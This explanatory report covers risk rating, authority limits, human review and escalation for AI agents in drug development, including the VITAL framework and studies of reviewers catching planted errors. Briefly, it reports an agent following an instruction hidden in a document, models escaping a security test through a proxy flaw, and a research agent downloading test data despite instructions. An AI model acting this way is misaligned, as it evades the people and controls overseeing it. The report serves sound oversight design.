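The most detailed framework for drug development is *VITAL*, which AstraZeneca, the CRO IQVIA, the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine developed together. A team uses it to rate the risk of a proposed use and to work out what evidence that use needs. *VITAL* doesn't itself settle how much autonomy an agent should have, but if the team can't produce the evidence, it has to give the agent a smaller role.

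### Rating the risk of a task

*VITAL* is based on a review of 113 sources, a comparison of existing standards, and interviews with 18 specialists in drug development and computing. Three IQVIA employees analysed the interviews. Of the sources, 72 were peer-reviewed papers and the rest were regulatory documents, preprints and industry material. Only 5 dealt with limits on autonomy and points where a person must approve, so on those subjects the method rests more on its developers' judgement than the size of the review suggests. Reviews and interviews are a reasonable way to collect practical knowledge, but they don't test whether the method works.

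The method has four layers. The team first describes the agent's job and rates its risk. It then puts eight basic controls in place, such as a list of approved data sources and tight limits on tools. Next it tests how the agent behaves, including how it plans, uses tools, passes work to other agents and deals with people. These tests cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as its answer, because an agent can search for the wrong molecule and still give a believable answer. Finally, the team documents all this so that an outsider can reconstruct why the company allowed the agent's use.

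The risk rating starts from a ladder with ten steps.

| Base score | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches a trial protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts the visit schedule |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Notes that the protocol has many procedures |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores feasibility against set thresholds |
| 5 | Recommends | Ranks possible measures of success for a trial |
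| 6 | Recommends using changing context | Ranks hospitals by staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to hospitals |
| 8 | Plans and acts to reach a goal | Works through open monitoring findings until they are closed |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Divides monitoring effort between cost, speed and risk |
| 10 | Changes its own decision rules | Updates its scoring as it learns |

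The team multiplies the base score by three numbers:

risk score = base score × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The reversibility multiplier is 1 if people can easily undo the result, 1.25 if they can partly undo it, and 1.5 if undoing it is difficult. The transparency multiplier has the same three values and rises as it becomes harder to see how the agent reached its answer. Patient impact is 1 if there is no plausible effect on patients, 1.25 for an indirect effect, 1.5 if the agent affects who can join a trial, and 3 for direct care or safety-critical actions. A score below 5 is Low, 5 to 10 is Moderate, 10 to 20 is High, 20 to 35 is Very High, and above 35 is Critical.

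Multiplying the base score by the patient multiplier would, on its own, underrate a simple tool with serious consequences. An agent that only helps a nurse look up the maximum dose would score 1 × 3 = 3, which is Low. The developers therefore set minimum ratings. Any agent with a patient multiplier of 3 is at least Very High, and it is Critical if its base score is 7 or more. An agent that affects trial eligibility is at least High.

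### Rating the agent before its safeguards

Under *VITAL*, the team first rates the agent's risk as if nobody checked its work, and counts human review only later, when it assesses how much risk remains. If the team instead rated the agent Low because a doctor signs every output, the team would not have to test the agent thoroughly or test whether the doctor catches its mistakes. Under FDA's draft method, by contrast, other evidence can reduce a model's influence, and so its risk, from the start.

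The base score should also reflect effective autonomy, which is what the agent could do with its tools, credentials and connections if a control failed. Nominal autonomy is what the workflow permits. For example, a site-selection agent may be allowed only to propose hospitals, but log in to the trial management system with an account that can also send invitations. If the agent mistook a comment for an approval, or followed an instruction hidden in a document, it could invite 40 hospitals by itself. Its base score should therefore be about 8, not 5 or 6.

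The easiest remedy is usually to give the agent an account that can't send invitations. Telling the agent not to send them is much weaker, because that works only if the model follows the instruction. *VITAL* cites OpenAI's failed security test as a warning, because the models got out through an unknown flaw in a proxy, a server that relays network traffic.

### Choosing hospitals and rescuing enrolment

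AstraZeneca's site-selection system is one of two real systems among the four cases in *VITAL*. One part reads the trial protocol, others gather data on hospitals and competing trials, and the system ranks the hospitals and compares combinations of countries. People choose the final sites. The developers give the system a base score of 5.5. They set the transparency multiplier at 1.25, because users may find it hard to challenge a ranking built from so many kinds of data, and leave the other multipliers at 1. The final score is 6.9, which rates as Moderate.

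Another assessor could easily rate the system higher. The ladder's example of a 6 is an agent that ranks sites by staffing, capacity and competing trials. The claim that site choice has no plausible effect on patients is debatable, since a badly run hospital can harm participants. With a base score of 6 and a patient multiplier of 1.25, the system would score 9.4. The developers also call the ranking easy to reverse because people can reject it before any hospital opens, which comes close to counting human review after all. If the assessor raised the reversibility multiplier to 1.25 as well, the score would be 11.7, or High.

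Even a Moderate rating calls for a good deal of evidence. The team has to register its data sources, control the versions of its ranking method and record what the system retrieved. It tests the system on varied protocols, with missing or conflicting data and with different weights for the criteria. It also checks whether the chosen hospitals represent different regions and populations. Trial operations staff judge the rankings, and the team compares them with past site choices, using pass marks it set beforehand. Past choices are an imperfect standard because most trials already enrol late, so an agent that matches them closely could repeat the same mistakes.

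The developers describe one failure that these tests should catch. The system correctly extracts the protocol's requirements and finds each hospital's past enrolment, but does not pass current capacity to the ranking step. A hospital that enrolled 30 patients last year but has since lost both its research nurses would still appear near the top, and nothing in the final list would look wrong. To find the fault, a team could delete the capacity figures for a few hospitals and see whether the system flags the gap or ranks those hospitals anyway.

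In the hypothetical enrolment-rescue case, an agent forecasts enrolment during a trial and looks for why some hospitals have fallen behind. It recommends remedies, such as extra support or new sites, but doesn't carry them out. Its base score is 6, only half a step above the site-selection system's. But a late or mistaken remedy can have lasting effects, people may disagree about the cause of a shortfall, and the remedy may change who gets into the trial. Each of the three multipliers is therefore 1.25, and the score is 6 × 1.25³ = 11.7, or High.

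The evidence needed changes accordingly. The team replays past trials up to a certain date and compares the agent's forecasts with what happened next. It counts false alarms and missed shortfalls, and tests the agent with incomplete reports and sudden changes in enrolment. It must also limit how old or incomplete the data may be, require approval before anyone acts on a recommendation, and record which recommendations people reject.

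Testing whether the agent finds the right cause is probably the hardest part. If a protocol excludes people with mild kidney disease, nearly every hospital may struggle to enrol. An agent that attributes slow enrolment to the hospitals might recommend opening ten more, which would have the same problem.

### What the method has not shown

*VITAL* hasn't yet shown that different assessors would give the same agent the same rating, or that companies using its method make fewer errors. Its multipliers are illustrative and weren't derived from data. When the paper tried a narrower range, enrolment rescue fell from High to Moderate, and a system that compares trial designs fell from Very High to High. A company could therefore adjust the multipliers until it got the category it wanted, perhaps without realising it. The formula also treats an agent at step 8 of the ladder as twice as risky as one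 at step 4, but there is no evidence for this. The score is more useful for choosing tests than for proving that an agent is safe enough.

A planned study of 12 to 18 months will cover three to five agent systems. It will mainly measure agreement between assessors, the time they need and the share of known failure types that testing detects. These measures are useful but don't directly show whether fewer errors reach real trials. The two organisations named for the study, AstraZeneca and IQVIA, helped to create the method.

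The companies also have a commercial interest in the method's success. AstraZeneca funded the work and developed both of the real systems. IQVIA sells an agent platform built with NVIDIA's technology, and claims that 19 of the 20 largest drug companies have begun using its agents. A widely accepted way to validate agents would make such products easier to sell. The paper's competing-interests statement mentions only two authors who work at AstraZeneca through a staffing firm. Still, the method isn't obviously lenient, since it puts one of AstraZeneca's read-only systems in the High category.

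### Capability, permission and the power to act

A simpler scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do, called its Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5 (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Separating Capability from Permission*). At A1, the agent performs single tasks on request. At A2 it gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4, it pursues a goal within set limits without approval for each step, and at A5 it runs under general policies with almost no human involvement. The agent's capability sets the highest level it could be allowed, and the company then chooses a level at which it finds the risk acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the application.

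In both of its published examples, ExxonMobil gives the AI system one level less autonomy than it could handle. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

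This scheme lets a company restrict an agent without having to argue that the agent is incompetent. But it leaves the hardest question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaire. A drug company would still need its own way to answer that question.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates an agent's autonomy (how much it does without a person) from its agency (what it can read and change). The agency scale runs from working only with supplied text (L1), through read-only access to outside sources (L3) and changes that are easy to undo (L4), to final submissions or payments (L5). Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more agency should usually have less autonomy. An agent that only reads and reports can run almost unattended, while one that can change official records needs a person at the important steps.

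Safin and Balta also treat reversibility as a property of the action itself. A manager's approval doesn't make a signed contract any easier to cancel. *VITAL* cites their paper for the idea of effective autonomy but uses the phrase differently. In their scheme, adding an approval step lowers effective autonomy, but in *VITAL*'s sense it doesn't, because the step might fail.

The schemes differ most on agents that plan a lot but change nothing. One example is AstraZeneca's other real system, which studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It plans the analysis, selects patient records and runs the statistics with read-only access, while people approve the question, the patient group, the plan and the report. The table compares this system with two versions of a site-selection agent. Only the first two scores in the VITAL column are published. The other entries come from applying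 each scheme's definitions.

| Task | *VITAL* | Zheng and colleagues | Safin and Balta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a disease with read-only access | 8 × 1.25 = 10, High | Capability C4; permission A3, because it carries out a supervised workflow | Agency L3; could run almost unattended |
| Rank hospitals for people to choose from | 5.5 × 1.25 = 6.9, Moderate | Capability C4; permission A2, because it only advises | Agency L3; could run almost unattended |
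| Choose hospitals and sign them up | 8 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 18.8, High | Capability C4; would need permission A4 to act without approval | Agency L5; a person should approve first |

*VITAL* puts both the disease-analysis system and the agent that signs up hospitals in its High category, although only the hospital agent can commit the company to a contract. Safin and Balta's scale shows that difference, but it may make the analysis system look safer than it is, because a wrong analysis can misdirect a whole drug programme without changing any records.

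A company can combine the schemes. It could first remove every tool the task doesn't need, then choose the lowest permission at which the agent is still useful, and use VITAL's tests to check whether the agent can handle that permission.

### When a review is worth its cost

When mistakes cost only money, a company can estimate whether a person should review every output. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, review catches a share *q* of those errors, and each uncaught error costs *L*, then review saves *p* × *q* × *L* per output on average. Review is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

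This expected-loss rule resembles the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule for factory inspection. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming advised inspecting every piece if the share of defective pieces exceeded the cost of inspecting a piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. His formula doesn't account for defects that the inspector misses, so the version here adds *q*.

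Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an agent's outputs are wrong, review catches 70% of those errors, and each review costs $500. Each review then saves, on average, 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 times the cost of an error.

| Cost of one error | Average saving per review | Cost of review | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (repeating an assay) | $140 | $500 | No |
| About $35,700 | $500 | $500 | Break-even |
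| $10 million (a mistake in a trial) | $140,000 | $500 | Yes |

Reviewing every assay decision would lose the company $360 per decision, so it might let the agent proceed and check only a sample of them. For the trial decision, the review is worth 280 times its cost. But the reviewer would still miss 30% of the errors, which would cost an average of $60,000 per output, so it would make sense to add a different kind of check, such as repeating the calculation with separate software.

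The rule depends on an error rate that the company may not know. If an error costs $50,000, a $500 review is worth its cost when more than about 1.4% of outputs are wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than this, a team would have to check about 210 outputs and find no errors. Those outputs would need to resemble the agent's future work, and the checkers would need to catch every error. The company would also have to measure how many errors its usual reviewers catch.

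Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. If one output in 100,000 caused a $1 billion loss, the expected loss would be $10,000 per output, but a company that couldn't survive the disaster shouldn't treat it as a running cost. The company would need about 300,000 outputs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. Errors can also happen together. If a new model misreads a unit of measurement, it might get every dose table wrong in the same week. For such risks, limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on an estimate of how often it will fail.

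Harm to trial participants shouldn't be part of this calculation. Agreeing to take part in research doesn't mean accepting extra danger so that the sponsor can save $500 on a review. If the sponsor put a price on injuries, it could conclude that preventing the cheaper ones wasn't worthwhile. It should first decide which checks the participants' safety requires, then apply the rule only to the remaining checks. *VITAL* similarly sets minimum patient ratings that a good score for transparency or reversibility can't cancel. The rule also can't remove a review that the law requires, such as the quality unit's approval of a batch.

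### Widening and withdrawing authority

A company can start an agent with very little authority and add more as evidence accumulates. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels of authority. At the lowest, called shadow mode, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At the second, a person approves each action. At the third, the agent acts by itself and a person checks a sample. At the highest, people only audit its work afterwards. Each skill has its own level, so an agent might send routine reminders to hospitals freely but only draft contract terms. Sensitive actions, such as legal commitments, need approval at every level, and the agent can't change its own settings.

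In shadow running for site selection, the study team could choose its 40 hospitals as usual while the agent makes a separate list that the team doesn't see. A year later, the team could compare both lists with actual enrolment. The agent couldn't influence the team's choices, but there would be enrolment data only for the hospitals the team chose. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether hospitals that only the agent picked would have enrolled better.

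*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes specific conditions for giving an agent more authority. The share of its outputs that people correct must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must authorise the change. If quality falls, the software reduces the agent's authority automatically. Read literally, the rule would never allow more authority for an agent that never needed correction, because its correction rate couldn't fall.

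A low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, a more serious problem that Weber and Taneja acknowledge. They recommend periodic checks with planted cases. Their evidence is thin, however. Their pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model as the judge, and didn't test the promotion rule. They also work for a small company that develops such a system.

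Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system in which an expert could approve each document's classification before the agent emailed it to a department. As accuracy improved, the developers dropped this step and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. This was sensible partly because the person who received a misdirected email could notice and correct the mistake. An agent that wrote directly to a trial database would have no recipient to catch its mistakes.

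Limits on an agent's spending and actions can reduce the damage when its judgement fails, as long as ordinary software enforces them. An agent limited to $2,000 per assay order could still place 50 orders in one night and spend $100,000, so it needs a monthly limit too. The purchasing system should reject any order that would exceed either limit, whatever reason the agent gives. Safin and Balta suggest that the agent make changes to important records in a draft first, so that people can discard mistakes before they become official.

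*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds a ceiling on an agent's authority that only a new decision by a person can raise, however well the agent performs. Below the ceiling, the company can reduce the agent's authority at any time and increase it when the evidence supports this. If the ceiling allows a site-selection agent to invite hospitals from an approved list, three years of excellent choices wouldn't entitle it to sign contracts. Past success shows that an agent is competent in ordinary conditions, but doesn't show that it would resist a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

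An agent provably can't exceed its autonomy ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and correctly identifies what the action could do. The proof is useful for designing such a system, but a company would still have to make sure its own software leaves no way around the monitor.

An agent's permission should also lapse after certain changes, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Zhang and Zhang propose that the company list in advance the changes after which a permission stays valid, and suspend the permission after any other change. A new language model, tool or data source might require a new decision. A new stage of the task might too, because an agent that starts sending invitations instead of drafting them poses a new risk even if its software is identical. *VITAL* similarly calls for revalidating the site-selection system after material changes to its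 data, ranking criteria, components or tool permissions.

After a model change, the agent's decisions should stay similar, even if its wording differs. To check this, the team could run the old and new versions several times on 30 past trials. If two runs of the old version usually agree on 36 of 40 hospitals, but the old and new versions agree on only 25, the team should find out why before the agent contacts another hospital, even though the new choices may be better. In the meantime, the team can return the agent to shadow mode. If an outside supplier hosts the model, the company also needs a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes. Otherwise, it may not know that it needs to retest.

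## Where should people review an agent's work, and how much does review catch?

People should review an AI agent's work just before any action that is hard to undo, and they need to see the sources and steps behind the result. They will still miss many errors. In two controlled studies from 2026, people caught only about 40% of the errors researchers had planted in AI output. None of the studies below tested reviewers of agents' work in drug or device development, so a company that relies on its reviewers has to measure how many errors they catch.

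### Where to put the review

Suppose an agent copies 1,000 laboratory reports into a trial database. It takes ten steps over each report, such as matching it to a participant and converting the units. It then locks the record, after which any change needs a formal correction. Suppose 20 of the records are wrong. The company could place human review in four ways.

| What people review | Number of checks | What this can catch | What it tends to miss |
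|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 | Errors before later steps build on them | Small errors in a long log; sound steps that add up to a bad result |
| Each record at the commitment point, just before locking | 1,000 | Errors that show in the finished record | Early errors that the finished record hides |
| A random 5% sample | 50 | Common errors, and roughly how often they occur | About 19 of the 20 wrong records |
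| Exceptions only | However many the software flags, say 30 | Records that look unusual | Wrong records that look normal |

People who review every step of an agent's work can still miss errors because they don't read long logs well. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they followed an agent's steps in a wordy display. Steps can also be individually correct but lead to a bad result. In an example from *VITAL*, an agent correctly calculates a trial's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) but recommends an unsuitable design because it gives the wrong weight to recruitment or the burden on participants.

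A commitment point is the moment before an order goes out, a participant receives a dose, someone locks a record or a submission leaves the company. The law already requires a person's approval at some of these points, such as the release of a batch. Review there is efficient because it comes while the company can still prevent the harm. But a long task usually needs earlier review points too. In *VITAL*'s trial-design case, people approve the assumptions, the weights for competing goals, the choice of scenarios and the final design. If the agent has given too little weight to the burden on participants, correcting that takes much less work before it has compared 50 designs than after. An early approval can't replace the last one, though, because the person who gave it hasn't seen what the agent did next.

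Reviewing a sample of an agent's work takes little time and helps a company estimate how often the agent is wrong, but it leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. In one pilot, physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted clinic notes, or 4.7%, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. An error that occurs once in 1,000 notes would affect seven or eight of the 7,545, and a random sample of 356 would have only about a 30% chance of including one. Sampling therefore suits work that people can still correct later.

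When people review only flagged cases, how many errors they catch depends heavily on how well the system flags them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only the cases it flagged, compared with 25 if ordinary review continued alongside. Even when the AI found every error it was able to detect, the figures were only 21 and 27, because it couldn't detect some types of error. These numbers come from the simulation's assumptions, not from real reviews. An agent that flags its own uncertain answers has the same weakness, because it won't flag wrong answers it is confident about.

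For the laboratory reports, a combination of software checks, targeted human review and random sampling would probably work best. Ordinary software could compare every record with the laboratory's own file and flag mismatches. A person would review the flagged records, plus every record that affects a dose or a participant's eligibility, before the agent could lock them. People would also check a random sample of the rest. If the software flagged 30 records, another 100 affected doses or eligibility, and the sample contained 50, people would check 180 records instead of 1,000.

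### Why the final report is not enough

A final report can look sound even though an early lookup was wrong, as in the liver search for the wrong molecule. For example, an agent might check participants' kidney test results against the limit in version 2 of the trial protocol, although the sponsor lowered the limit in version 3. A doctor who reads the report sees a plausible limit and correct comparisons, and is unlikely to find the mistake without seeing which version the agent opened.

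*VITAL* treats review as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch their errors. In the kidney example, a reviewer could find the wrong version afterwards, as long as the agent's log shows it and nobody has yet acted on the report, so constant supervision isn't required.

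Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how much a record of an agent's steps helps reviewers find errors. They planted errors in a research paper that an agent had written about protein mutations, and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had only the paper and the code, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had the agent's full records and an AI "audit agent" that could search them, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

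The difference is striking, but the study was very small and the researchers were testing their own tool. The second group also had both the records and the AI helper, so the result can't show which mattered more. Only 14 of the 33 problems this group reported matched a planted error. The other 19 may have been false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted.

Queen and colleagues also tested AI auditors without people, which better shows what the records contribute. They falsified 25 of 50 claims from an agent's research and scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of false claims an auditor finds with how often the claims it flags are false. A perfect score is 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the agent's records and 0.268 with the report alone.

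The records also have to be easy to search. All three auditors who reviewed a different agent's files missed that the report had left out a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to test it. The evidence was in the files, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

Better presentation doesn't automatically make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that an AI system's explanations of its answers don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Showing reviewers the source itself therefore seems better. In the kidney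 example, the screen could show the limit beside the protocol page it came from, with the version number, and list any results the agent left out.

### How many errors people catch

Some of the best evidence on automation bias comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

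The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These figures average all six cases, three of which came with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, first-choice accuracy fell by about 29 points in the other three. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

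Experienced reviewers are also misled by wrong AI suggestions, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

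The study closest to reviewing an agent's work is about programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

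People who missed an error usually didn't suspect it. In 79% of the failed tasks, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company would learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better sign, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the error.

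Experts who judged AI ratings of teaching videos did about as well as the programmers. In *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors when the AI's rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off.

People are poor at finding errors in human work, too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a scientific paper, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. A company that replaces human drafts with an agent's may be relying on a check that didn't work very well on human drafts either.

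Review can work much better when reviewers know what the answer should be. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking such a note can often compare it with a recording or their memory of the visit, but someone reviewing an agent's literature search has no such memory to draw on unless they repeat part of the search. Omissions are hard to spot even in clinical notes.

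These results only partly apply to drug and device development. A statistician or safety physician usually knows the subject better than a volunteer in an experiment, may have more time, and works under written procedures. But the advice in these studies was often wrong, in half the doctors' cases and 12 of the 40 later mammograms, whereas a good agent might be wrong 2% of the time. People who rarely see an error may well stop looking for one. One regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked the system's work at first, then let it carry on once it seemed to be doing a good job.

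These studies also don't cover AI-assisted safety case processing, literature screening or regulatory writing, so they don't supply a catch rate for those tasks. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common for AI to recommend and a person to decide in batch release and the handling of manufacturing deviations. A manufacturer that works this way needs to know how often that person would reject a wrong recommendation.

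### What happens when the volume grows

Suppose one person reviews all 1,000 laboratory records, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 14 and misses 6, while one who catches 40% finds 8 and misses 12.

The reviewer's catch rate also depends on how much time they have. A reviewer with 40 hours to check 1,000 records can spend 2.4 minutes on each. If the agent then processes 2,000 records and the reviewer gets no extra time, they have 1.2 minutes for each. At the same 2% error rate, about 40 of those records are wrong. If the time pressure lowers the catch rate from 70% to 40%, about 24 errors get through, four times as many as before.

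How far the rate would fall is uncertain. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that detection can depend closely on effort, at least for an AI reviewer. The reviewer had to find errors in drafts about company accounts and could look up individual lines in the original statements. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may spread their effort differently, but they can't compare a figure with its source if they have no time to open it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AI systems may make errors that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers under time pressure may not know what to look for.

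Real review can take much longer than 2.4 minutes. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. At that rate, 1,000 records would take 75 hours.

False alarms add to the work. In a set of 1,000 records with 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors but wrongly questions 10% of the correct records, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, would raise 112 objections, 98 of them mistaken. Colleagues who have to answer them all may come to see the reviewer as a nuisance, and the reviewer may then object less.

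Having the agent produce less is often the easiest way to give reviewers more time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. Similarly, an agent that summarizes every new paper on a drug gives the safety team more to read, even when nobody needs the summary.

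### Which remedies help

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the AI's. *EduPanel* gives some support for this. The experts in that study could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's but rarely did, even when they had recognised an AI rating as poor. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect reviewers from bad advice, but it also makes them slower to accept good advice. The experts adopted the AI's view in only 16% of the cases where it was correct. The method also requires the reviewer to repeat the work, so it makes most sense for a short, important judgement, such as whether a drug probably caused a participant's liver injury. A safety physician could write down their answer before opening the agent's assessment.

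Planted errors are more useful for measuring attention than for maintaining it. In the programming study, participants caught half of the hidden errors (12 of 24) when the task came directly after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Across all tasks, they did no better after a visible failure than before one. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Every group received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

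A company could measure a reviewer's catch rate by mixing 20 wrong records into a month's work and removing them before anyone uses the data. If the reviewer catches 14, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. A much more precise estimate would require several months of results or several reviewers. The planted errors should include omissions and wrong sources as well as wrong numbers, since a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate the catch rate.

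As with agents that check each other, a second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different errors. If each catches 70% of the 20 errors and their misses are unrelated, about two errors remain. If they miss the same ones, six remain, and the company has paid for a second review that caught nothing new. The second person should therefore work without seeing the first person's verdict, and preferably start from different evidence. For example, one reviewer might read the agent's report while the other reads the original laboratory files.

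AI reviewers can complement one another too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together all the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a person who received every system's objections might have to sort through many wrong ones.

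AI reviewers also seem to catch some kinds of error better than others. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. In a separate comparison, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. It would be sensible for software and AI reviewers to check figures and sources first, so that people can spend their time judging whether the analysis answers the right question. *VITAL* likewise treats automated checkers as a supplement to expert judgement where outputs influence clinical development decisions.

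AI can also direct people's attention. In a second randomised trial with physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the note from that of the rating. A green light on a wrong answer could also make review worse, so a company would need to check how often wrong answers get one.

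Training alone seems less effective. The 44 physicians in the first trial still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Short training packages for peer reviewers brought only modest improvements.

None of these studies tested rotation, in which reviewers take turns so that nobody checks the same agent for months. Rotation might reduce boredom and misplaced trust, but each new reviewer has to learn what normal output looks like. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that rotation could do harm if it replaces a specialist with someone who is available but less expert.

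The studies didn't test reviewers' authority to stop work either, but the case for it is strong. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own, so reviewers may notice a problem and still not act on it. A reviewer who suspects that an agent has used the wrong protocol should be able to pause it at once, without first proving the error or asking the manager whose deadline is at risk. The software has to enforce that pause, because the reviewer has no real authority if the agent still locks records at midnight without approval. An urgent safety finding also needs its own route to someone who can act on it.

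### When review becomes a formality

Critics of mandatory review can argue that it often protects the company more than the patient. Suppose a quality manager has to approve 300 agent-written documents in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each, which isn't enough to open the sources. When an error gets through, the company points to the manager's signature. The manager takes the blame for an error they had almost no chance of finding, while the people who set the workload and chose the agent do not. The signature may even make things worse, because others who see it assume that someone has checked the document and look less carefully.

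This is a good argument against having reviewers sign off without time or evidence, but a weaker one against review itself. A reviewer who catches only 40% of the errors still stops 8 of the 20 wrong laboratory records, any one of which might have led to a wrong dose. Review can also uncover problems that no summary would show. With the audit agent's help, a reviewer in *DiscoveryAgent* traced some suspicious predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded despite instructions to avoid it. Because the records showed when the download had happened, the researchers were able to go back to an earlier saved version, block the download and repeat the work.

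A company can tell which kind of review it has from the records its systems already keep of how long each document stayed open, how often the reviewer looked at a source and how many outputs they rejected. If an agent is wrong about 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors should reject about eight outputs in every 1,000. A reviewer who has approved 1,000 in a row is almost certainly catching a smaller share, unless the agent has become much more accurate. The company should then give the reviewer fewer documents and better access to the sources, or reduce what the agent may do. Requiring a second signature under the same conditions would mostly add another person to hold responsible, and would catch few additional errors.

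## Which findings must be escalated, to whom and how fast?

A sponsor must tell regulators within 7 days about an unexpected drug reaction that kills a trial participant or puts one at immediate risk of death, and within 15 days about other serious unexpected reactions. Those limits apply to the report, but a doctor must withhold the next dose at once if it could hurt someone. Escalation means passing a finding, within a set time, to a person or body with the duty and power to act on it. An AI agent can speed this up, but it is dangerous to let the agent also decide that a finding doesn't need to be escalated.

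### Four kinds of major finding

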